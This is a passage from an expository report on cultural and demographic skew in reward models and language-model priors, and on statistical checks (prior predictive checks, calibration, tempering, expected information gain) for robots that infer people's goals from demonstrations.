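If an answer written for the male prompt and one written for the female prompt score equally under the female prompt, the first would lead by 0.379 − 0.088 = 0.291 on average under the male prompt. In the Bradley–Terry model, this lead raises the first answer's chance of being preferred from 50% to 57%. The equivalent figure for race is 54%.

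These shifts are small, but training can amplify them. Demir and colleagues fine-tuned a small model only on conversations without references to people, then trained it to maximise this reward. Its answers became more helpful, but they also differed more between the two prompts in a pair. The experiment covers one reward model and two attributes, each with only two values.

An auditor also has to decide when a difference between answers would be wrong. Demir and colleagues labelled 379 other pairs as cases where the attribute should change the answer, such as a request for notable female or male filmmakers, and 466 as cases where it would be reasonable either to change the answer or to keep it the same. They acknowledge that these labels are value judgements that others could dispute.

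A robot that ignores the dinner guest's community will probably misread her, but one that relies on it will conclude that every guest from that community is probably being polite, including the 30% who disliked the food.

### Skew across countries and languages

The World Values Survey asks people in more than 100 countries about subjects such as religion, authority and trust. Researchers often summarise the answers on two scales. One runs from traditional to secular values, and the other from survival (a priority on economic and physical security) to self-expression (a priority on quality of life). For *EVALUESTEER*, Ghate, Liu and colleagues (2025) wrote pairs of chatbot answers that lean towards opposite ends of these scales. They had two reward models and four language models choose between them without any information about the user.

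The six models leaned clearly towards secular values and moderately towards self-expression. For example, they favoured answers that gave God little importance and showed little national pride. They differed on abortion, homosexuality and whether other people can be trusted. Among about 94,000 survey respondents, 29% combine secular and self-expression values. The largest group, 41%, combines traditional and survival values.

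This lean is surprising given Elle's match with less educated Southerners, but the two studies used different models, populations and measures. Elle's measure can favour groups whose members disagree, whereas this test counts only which answer the model chooses. This test is therefore better evidence about the direction of a lean, though it uses just 24 conversations, all written by GPT-4o.

A model can know about a culture without sharing its values. *Evaluating and Improving Cultural Awareness of Reward Models for LLM Alignment* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tests both with questions about ten cultures, each written in that culture's language. A model must pick the one suitable answer out of four, so guessing would score 25%. The table gives accuracy in percent for two language models acting as judges and two trained reward models.

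| Model | German | Chinese | English | Vietnamese | Arabic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B (judge) | 83.4 | 81.4 | 71.5 | 78.4 | 69.9 |
| GPT-4.1 (judge) | 85.3 | 78.3 | 71.5 | 73.5 | 70.4 |
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | 78.1 | 74.9 | 75.9 | 69.9 | 67.6 |
| INF-ORM-Llama3.1-70B | 75.3 | 71.9 | 77.5 | 64.3 | 66.9 |

The questions differ between languages, so a low score for Arabic may be partly due to harder questions. Comparing models on the same questions avoids this problem. Qwen3 beats the Llama-based reward model by 14 points in Vietnamese and loses to it by 6 in English, so a developer who tested only in English would choose the weaker model for Vietnamese users.

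Questions about values were the hardest. Zhang and colleagues also edited some answers about everyday cultural knowledge, changing either the central cultural fact or only surface features, such as the wording or an explicit mention of the culture. The best models' scores changed mainly when the fact did, while the weaker models' scores changed mainly with the surface features.

Such weaknesses seem to carry over to chatbots trained with these reward models. Across chatbots trained with 17 different reward models, the reward model's accuracy on this test explained more than 60% of the variation in how well the chatbots handled cultural questions. Accuracy on a general multilingual test explained less than 10%, so general ability is unlikely to be the whole reason.

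*Lower-Resource, Higher Scores* (2026) reports that language-model evaluators favour languages with less training data. An evaluator can give high scores to every answer in a language and still fail to tell good answers from bad ones.

Vision-language models also perform unevenly across cultures. *Are Vision Language Models Cross-Cultural Theory of Mind Reasoners?* (2025) reviews a 2024 test in which GPT-4V's accuracy on questions about pictures ranged from 43% to 72% across 11 countries. Models did worse on food and drink than on clothing and rituals. GPT-4V is now an old model, but the paper's criticism of existing tests is less likely to date. It argues that they measure whether models can recognise objects and customs, not whether models can work out how culture shapes what people think.

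### How much depends on the question

The main objection to this research is that results may reflect the format of the question more than the model's values. Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, gave five language models 180 survey questions with known answers from 15 countries. They changed only the order of the options, or whether the model replied with a number or with the text of an option. These changes often moved a model's answers by more than the standard deviation between countries, which was 0.114 on a scale from 0 to 1.

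They found similar effects when models compared job applicants' cover letters, rewritten to express opposite cultural values such as individualism and collectivism. The results changed significantly on three of six cultural dimensions when the model had to give reasons before its rating, and also when it was told to act as a job applicant or career coach instead of a hiring manager. Ratings on a fourth dimension, attitudes to unequal power, hardly moved under any change.

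Earlier work found that GPT-4o values lives in some countries more than in others. Khan and colleagues also found unequal values when the model had to choose, but when they added "no preference" as an option, GPT-4o picked it every time. This doesn't prove that the model values the lives equally. It may have learned that "no preference" is the proper reply to such a question, and could still favor some countries in a task that forces a choice. Khan and colleagues don't claim that these evaluations are fundamentally invalid.

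The objection applies most strongly to Elle's ranking of groups, because the main experiments used one multiple-choice format. Agreement among the seven reward models does little to address it, since all of them received that format. A reward model always gives a score, so the problem with "no preference" doesn't arise, but its scores may still depend on how the options are worded.

The evidence that reward models are less accurate on African American Language (AAL) is stronger. Mire and colleagues compared many varied prompts with their AAL translations in the same format, and every model was less accurate on the translations. The quality of those translations is a bigger concern. The study's finding that reward models score AAL text lower is weaker, because it didn't hold consistently for text from real speakers.

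The bonus for answers written for a particular race or gender also remains, at least for Skywork-Reward-V2. It was measured on identical answers to many ordinary requests, so the order of survey options can't explain it.

The evidence for the lean towards secular values is moderate. Ghate and colleagues used ordinary chatbot answers and balanced their style, and the models agreed on several of the questions. Testing a larger and more varied set of conversations would show how general the lean is.

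### Telling the model about the person

Elle tested whether telling a reward model which group it is serving corrects a skew. In most cases the models matched the group better without the added text. The text took three forms: a short description of a person from the group (effect size 0.086), an instruction to answer as a member of it (0.148), and a survey question whose answer names the group (0.064). The effect on stereotypes was unpredictable, since two reward models became more likely to favour them and one became less likely.

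Khan and colleagues asked language models to answer as people from particular countries. The average distance between a model's answers and people's answers was 6.14 times the average distance between the answers of two countries. A prompt optimised on half of the questions reduced this ratio to 1.94. A researcher predicting answers from Nigeria would, on average, do better to use Brazil's survey results than to tell a model to answer as a Nigerian.

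Part of the trouble may be that models understate the differences between countries. *An Evaluation of Cultural Value Alignment in LLM* (2025) found that models' answers for different countries lay close together, near the middle of most scales and far from the survey results. In the dinner example, a model given the guest's community might lower its prior for A only from 0.9 to 0.6. The posterior would then be 50%, still well above the correct 22%.

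Facts about the individual help more than the name of a group. When Ghate and colleagues gave models about 200 statements of a user's values and four about her preferred style, the best model chose the right answer about 75% of the time. With only the statements relevant to the question, accuracy was above 99%, partly because they had kept only conversations in which GPT-4.1 succeeded with those statements. Still, the result means that the statements contained the necessary information and that the models had trouble finding the relevant ones in a long profile.

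The models also had trouble weighing a user's values against her preferred style. When one answer matched her values and the other matched her style, the models favoured style by 33 percentage points on average. For example, a religious user who likes short answers would often get a short secular answer instead of a longer religious one. The bias persisted when Ghate and colleagues cut the user's profile to four statements about values and four about style.

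### Where a skew comes from

Pretraining text, the people who compare answers, and the wording of the prompt can each introduce a skew. Pretraining data for images cover the world very unevenly. *Where Do Images Come From?* (2026) found that, in a large English-language dataset, 15 countries accounted for 77.2% of the captions that mention a location. Across three datasets, the number of captions from a country had a correlation of 0.82 with the size of its economy. African countries accounted for 3.8% of captions and South American countries for 1.8%.

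An early example in text comes from *The ghost in the machine speaks with an American accent* (Johnson et al., 2026), which had a 2021 version of GPT-3 summarise documents from several cultures. The model's summaries presented Australia's firearm policy as a threat to liberty and a humanitarian appeal by Angela Merkel as a call for immigration control. The example is too old to be evidence about current models, but preference raters are an unlikely cause because this version had little training on people's preferences. The differences between Llama- and Gemma-based reward models trained on the same preference pairs also point to pretraining.

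Less is known about the raters, because few preference datasets document who they were. Ahmed, Birhane and colleagues (2026) reviewed 94 papers in *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* and found that most never define human values and use preferences as a substitute. They also describe a move from human raters to synthetic data and judgements by language models. When a language model does the rating, a skew that seems to come from the raters may come from that model's pretraining.

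A controlled experiment could separate these sources. Researchers could, for example, train four reward models, one for each pairing of two base models with two communities of raters, and count how often each model scores reading A higher on the same set of stories.

| Base model | Raters from community 1 | Raters from community 2 |
|---|---|---|
| X | 80% | 60% |
| Y | 74% | 54% |

If changing the raters moved the result by 20 points and changing the base model moved it by 6, the researchers would then reword the stories. If rewording alone moved the result by 8 points, the 6-point difference between base models could be due to wording, but the 20-point difference between raters probably wouldn't be. The researchers would also have to repeat the training with different random seeds.

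### From reward models to demonstrations

These audits test how models score text, answer questions or judge pictures. None of them tests how models infer a reward from demonstrations, so they don't show that a robot with a pretrained prior would misread some groups' behaviour more often than others'.

The closest study is *Cross-Cultural Value Attribution in Large Vision-Language Models* by Howard, Su and Fraser (2026). They showed models images of the same person in different cultural settings and asked about the person's moral, ethical and political values. Across 4.8 million outputs, they used survey data to measure bias and found three patterns that recurred in models of different designs. The effects of nationality came mainly from the text, while those of religion and social class depended strongly on the image. Images from a robot's camera could therefore introduce bias even if nobody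 mentioned the person's background. However, the models saw people in settings rather than demonstrations, so they had no sequence of actions to explain.

The skew might matter less in a robot that also learns from behaviour, because enough observed behaviour can outweigh a prior. Many household aims, such as keeping coffee off a laptop, also probably differ little between communities.

It might also matter more, because a language model that estimates likelihoods can skew those too. Suppose the robot has the correct prior for the guest's community, 0.3 for A and 0.7 for B, but the language model treats warm thanks as a way to hide dislike and rates them 1.5 times as likely under A as under B. The posterior for A is then 0.45/1.15, or 39%, instead of 22%.

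Researchers could measure this directly by running the cooking test with cooks from several communities. The cooks would write down their aims in advance, and researchers would compare how often the system infers the wrong aims for each group. Repeating the test with equal priors and the same likelihoods would show how much of any difference comes from the prior.

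## Testing the prior and letting demonstrations correct it

A designer can run four checks on an outside prior before a robot acts on it. She should decide in advance which result of each check would stop deployment, because a bad result is easy to explain away afterwards.

### Look at the behaviour the prior produces

The first check, which statisticians call a prior predictive check, needs no demonstrations. The designer draws perhaps 100 reward functions from the prior, plans with each one and looks at the resulting behaviour. This is useful because numbers that look reasonable can lead to absurd behaviour.

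Arcanjo, Li and Stein (2026), in *Agentic-Priors*, asked a language model to express travellers' preferences in monetary terms, such as how many Swiss francs someone would pay to save an hour. They turned the answers into a prior over the weights on cost and travel time. They also asked the model for plausible ranges, but had to widen these about 16-fold because they were too narrow.

A prior predictive check can reveal that a prior is too narrow, and also whether widening it causes a new problem. In an invented example, the model's prior for the value of an hour has a mean of 30 francs and a standard deviation of 2. A faster train costs 20 francs more and saves half an hour, so only travellers who value an hour at more than 40 francs should take it. Almost no travellers simulated from this prior would choose the fast train, though some real travellers surely would. With a standard deviation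 of 32, 38% of simulated travellers choose it, but 17% place a negative value on time, meaning they would pay to make the journey longer. A distribution that allows only positive values would avoid this second problem.

The designer should stop if more than a small, preset share of the draws leads to behaviour nobody wants, such as carrying coffee over a keyboard. She should also stop if the draws never produce something people are known to do. The second problem is easier to miss because each draw looks sensible on its own.

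Some priors, like MandRIL's, are starting points for training, so the designer can't sample reward functions from them. She can instead adapt the starting point to a range of made-up demonstrations and check what behavior each resulting reward produces. A vision-language model's score is a single reward function, so she can train a simulated robot on it and watch what the robot does.

### Rearrange the setting

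The second check is to infer the reward in one setting and test it in another, as Xu and colleagues did by moving the sprites in SpriteWorld. This works best when the leading explanations predict different behaviour in the new setting. In the mug example, the designer would swap the laptop and the colleague, ask the same person for new demonstrations and compare them with the robot's plan.

She should run the same test with a reward inferred from the original demonstrations under a flat prior, which gives every hypothesis the same probability. If the outside prior does worse than the flat one, it is causing negative transfer and she should stop. She should also stop if the robot does anything in the new setting that she had ruled out beforehand, even if its average performance is good.

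Testing a few rearrangements can't rule out rare failures. If the robot does no harm in 60 independent trials, the designer can be 95% confident only that it does harm in less than about 5% of such settings. Lowering that bound to 1% takes about 300 trials without harm.

### Change the prior

The third check is to repeat the inference with a flat prior and with priors from several models. Suppose the demonstrations favour "keep the mug away from the laptop" over its opposite by 50 to 1, but favour "keep the mug near the colleague" by only 1.2 to 1. Model X's prior odds are 4 to 1 for each conclusion, and model Y's are 3 to 1 against each.

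| Prior | Away from the laptop | Near the colleague |
|---|---|---|
| Flat | 98% | 55% |
| Model X | 99.5% | 83% |
| Model Y | 94% | 29% |

The conclusion about the laptop comes from the demonstrations, while the one about the colleague depends on which model the designer picked. The robot shouldn't take an action that could do harm based on a conclusion that changes with the model, unless it has more evidence. Comparing the results with those from a flat prior shows how much the outside prior contributes, though a flat prior isn't neutral either, because it depends on how the list divides up the goals.

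Arcanjo and colleagues tested their prior on seven public datasets of people's choices between trips, cars, beers and credit cards. Before seeing any of a person's choices, it predicted them 5 to 40 percentage points more accurately than an uninformed prior. Unlike the goal-inference systems, this test provides direct evidence that a language model can write a useful prior.

The benefit is limited, though. The prior was worth about as much as surveying 6 to 40 people when measured by log-loss, which penalises confident mistakes, but when measured by accuracy it was worth at most about six people on all but one dataset. On most datasets, a prior based only on the task did almost as well as one that also used facts about the person. The model's training data may also have included published analyses of these datasets, so a new survey would be a fairer test.

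### Why agreement between models is weak evidence

Priors from several models can agree and still be wrong, because models trained on similar text can make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models. On one set of questions with four options each, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. More accurate models shared more of their errors, even when different companies had built them. Some of the shared errors probably come from wrong options that would tempt anyone, but agreement on those options is no better as evidence.

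Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured how much independent evidence a panel of models provides when it judges which of two answers is better. If n judges have an average correlation of ρ between their errors, the panel is worth

n_eff = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent judges. Ten judges built from five open-weight models had a correlation of 0.21, which makes them worth about 3.5. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were each right 91–93% of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so together they were worth only 1.4 judges. Hard questions that defeat every model don't seem to explain this, because adjusting for difficulty hardly changed the correlation among the leading models.

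Other studies also suggest that models make correlated errors. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), all nine judges were wrong on 51 items, when fewer than one would be expected if their errors were independent. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, less often than the best single model (90.5%). *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) reports a correlation of 0.77 between three models' forecasting errors, but its measure exaggerates the problem. It subtracts the outcome from the forecast, so two forecasters who answered 50% to every question would have perfectly correlated errors.

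Suppose each of three models is right 80% of the time about which of two goals is more common, and all three choose "protect the laptop". If their errors were independent, their agreement would favour that goal by 4³, or 64 to 1. If the three count as only 1.4 independent models (n_eff = 1.4), their agreement favours it by 4^1.4, or about 7 to 1. The second figure is rough, because n_eff describes the variance of an average, not the accuracy of a vote.

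These studies used questions with accepted answers, and none measured priors over people's goals. Shared training text is still a reason to expect models to share errors about goals, and those errors would be harder to notice without accepted answers to check against. A small survey of the people who will live with the robot is therefore a better check on a model's prior than another model. If a conclusion reverses under a flat prior, the designer should attribute it to the prior, even when every model agrees.

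### Compare with people whose aims are known

The fourth check is calibration. When the system gives a goal 90% probability, that goal should be the right one about 90% of the time. The designer could check this against the aims that the cooks write down in advance. Out of 50 goals given 90% probability, about 45 should be right. A calibrated system would get 39 or fewer right less than 1% of the time, so the designer should not deploy a system that scores that low. The designer should count each community separately.

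Poor calibration can come from the prior, from the likelihood or from the software that combines them. It makes sense to test the software first, on simulated people. Bajgar and colleagues did this on 100 random grids, with five short demonstrations on each. They measured how often the true reward of a square fell inside the range to which a method assigned 90% probability.

| Method | True reward inside the 90% range |
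|---|---|
| ValueWalk, a slow but accurate sampler | 89% |
| QVIRL, their faster approximation | 90% |
| AVRIL, an earlier fast approximation | 52% |

AVRIL was badly overconfident. On a scale where random behaviour scores 0 and the best possible policy scores 100, planning with AVRIL's average reward scored −22, while planning with QVIRL's scored 71. A designer who saw results like AVRIL's in tests with people might wrongly blame the prior.

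### How many demonstrations overturn a wrong prior

Suppose the prior is 99 to 1 against the true goal, and each independent demonstration favours the true goal by 3 to 1. The odds for the true goal after n demonstrations are 3ⁿ to 99.

| Demonstrations | Odds for the truth | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 to 99 | 1% |
| 3 | 27 to 99 | 21% |
| 4 | 81 to 99 | 45% |
| 5 | 243 to 99 | 71% |
| 7 | 2,187 to 99 | 96% |

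It takes five demonstrations to pass even odds, but real demonstrations are less consistent. If each has a 75% chance of favouring the true goal by 3 to 1 and a 25% chance of favouring the wrong goal by 3 to 1, passing even odds takes ten on average. Both counts assume the demonstrations are independent. Five recordings from one morning, when a chair happened to block the direct path, may provide little more evidence than one.

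If the demonstrations favour neither goal, the odds stay at 99 to 1 even after a thousand of them. A flat prior would not identify the true goal either, because it would leave both at 50%. The designer needs a new setting in which the two goals lead to different behaviour, or another kind of evidence, such as the person's answer to a question. No new setting can distinguish a person who plans well for a goal from one who wants the opposite and plans perversely, because both behave the same way everywhere. Choosing between those explanations requires a normative assumption.

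Demonstrations can favour the wrong goal if the observer misjudges how people err. Weakening the prior would then only make the observer settle on that goal sooner, so the designer should first check the likelihood, which contains the observer's assumptions about human error.

### Weakening the prior

Tempering weakens a prior by raising it to a power t between 0 and 1 and rescaling the result. A power of ½ turns odds of 99 to 1 into about 10 to 1, so three demonstrations are enough to outweigh the prior instead of five.

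Tempering also discards correct information. Tempering a normal prior divides its variance by t. In the earlier example of drinks and electronics, owners' weights had a mean of 2.0 and a variance of 0.25, and one demonstration suggested a weight of 0.5.

| Power | Estimate | Average squared error, all owners | Average squared error, owner whose true weight is 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (full prior) | 1.7 | 0.20 | 1.5 |
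| ¼ | 1.25 | 0.31 | 0.8 |
| 0 (no prior) | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

Raising the prior to the power ¼ nearly halves the error for this unusual owner but increases the average error by about half. Arcanjo and colleagues had to make the model's ranges 16 times as wide, which for a normal prior amounts to a power of 1/256.

Tempering can't rescue a goal with zero probability, because zero to any positive power is still zero. Mixing can:

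new prior = (1 − ε) × old prior + ε × broad prior

Suppose the old prior puts all its probability on one goal, the broad prior gives 100 goals 1% each, and ε is 0.1. A goal that had zero probability now has 0.001, against 0.901 for the favourite. Seven demonstrations that each favour the new goal by 3 to 1 would make it the more probable of the two. If the old prior was right, mixing in the broad one does little harm, since no goal loses more than a tenth of its probability. But the broad prior also gives some probability to goals like soaking the laptop, which the designer may have good reason to exclude, and it can't give any to a goal that is missing from the list.

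The designer can also keep separate priors for different groups. *GUIDE* (Tiwari, Jabarian and colleagues, 2026) gives each new investor a prior based on similar people in a large survey. It adds this prior only after a first round of questions, so that the prior doesn't bias what the system explores. Separate priors leave less data for each group, require people to disclose which group they belong to, and can still be wrong about an individual. The designer can avoid the last problem by keeping a prior for each person and using yesterday's posterior as today's prior. But that prior contains nothing personal on the first day, and it can go out of date as the person changes their mind.

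### Asking the person

A question can settle in seconds what many demonstrations leave open, if it is the right question. The standard measure is expected information gain, the amount by which an answer should reduce uncertainty about the goal:

gain = H(answer) − average over goals of H(answer, given the goal)

H is entropy, measured in bits. It is 1 for a fair coin toss and 0 when the answer is certain. Suppose a robot thinks "protect the laptop" and "bring the colleague a drink" are equally likely.

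| Question | Chance of "yes" if protecting the laptop | Chance of "yes" if bringing a drink | H(answer) | Average H given the goal | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Should I keep drinks away from the laptop?" | 95% | 10% | 1.00 | 0.38 | 0.62 |
| "Do you like jazz?" | 50% | 50% | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 |

The robot can't predict the answer to either question, but only the first answer would tell it anything about the mug.

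Choudhury, Williamson and colleagues (2025) use this measure in *BED-LLM* to choose a language model's questions. The model lists hypotheses, and the system removes those that conflict with earlier answers. It weights the rest equally because the model's own prior was heavily overconfident in a few hypotheses. It then calculates the gain for each question the model proposes and asks the one with the highest gain.

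They tested the method on the game 20 Questions, with 100 targets in each category. The table shows how often GPT-4o found the target.

| Method | Animals | Celebrities | Things |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model chooses its own questions | 45% | 45% | 34% |
| Question that splits the list most evenly | 83% | 63% | 40% |
| BED-LLM | 93% | 86% | 64% |
| BED-LLM with the model's own beliefs | 25% | 52% | 19% |

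In the last row, the system still picks the question with the highest gain, but it uses the model's own beliefs about the target instead of the filtered list. In two categories, this performs worse than letting the model ask questions without this selection step.

An overconfident prior also makes a robot underestimate how useful a question is. If the robot were 99% sure that the person wants to protect the laptop, the gain from the question about drinks would fall from 0.62 to 0.03 bits. A robot that asks only when the gain exceeds some threshold would then not ask, even if its prior was wrong. Bajgar and colleagues saw a related failure when their methods chose where the expert should demonstrate next. The overconfident method, AVRIL, stopped improving after about ten requests, while QVIRL did almost as well as the accurate sampler over 30 requests. A designer can reduce this danger by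 calculating the gain with a weakened prior, or by requiring the robot to ask before any action that can't be undone.

Preferences are harder to infer than the name of an animal. Choudhury and colleagues also had models ask five questions about someone's taste in films and then recommend ten. BED-LLM's recommendations got better ratings than those of a model that chose its own questions, but the improvement was smaller than in the game. Tiwari and colleagues had their system choose among several kinds of question by expected gain, including comparisons between two options and questions about firm rules. The system made better recommendations early in the conversation, but mixing question types made later recommendations less stable. Both studies used simulated users to answer the questions.

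Real people get tired of questions, and they don't always say what they want.
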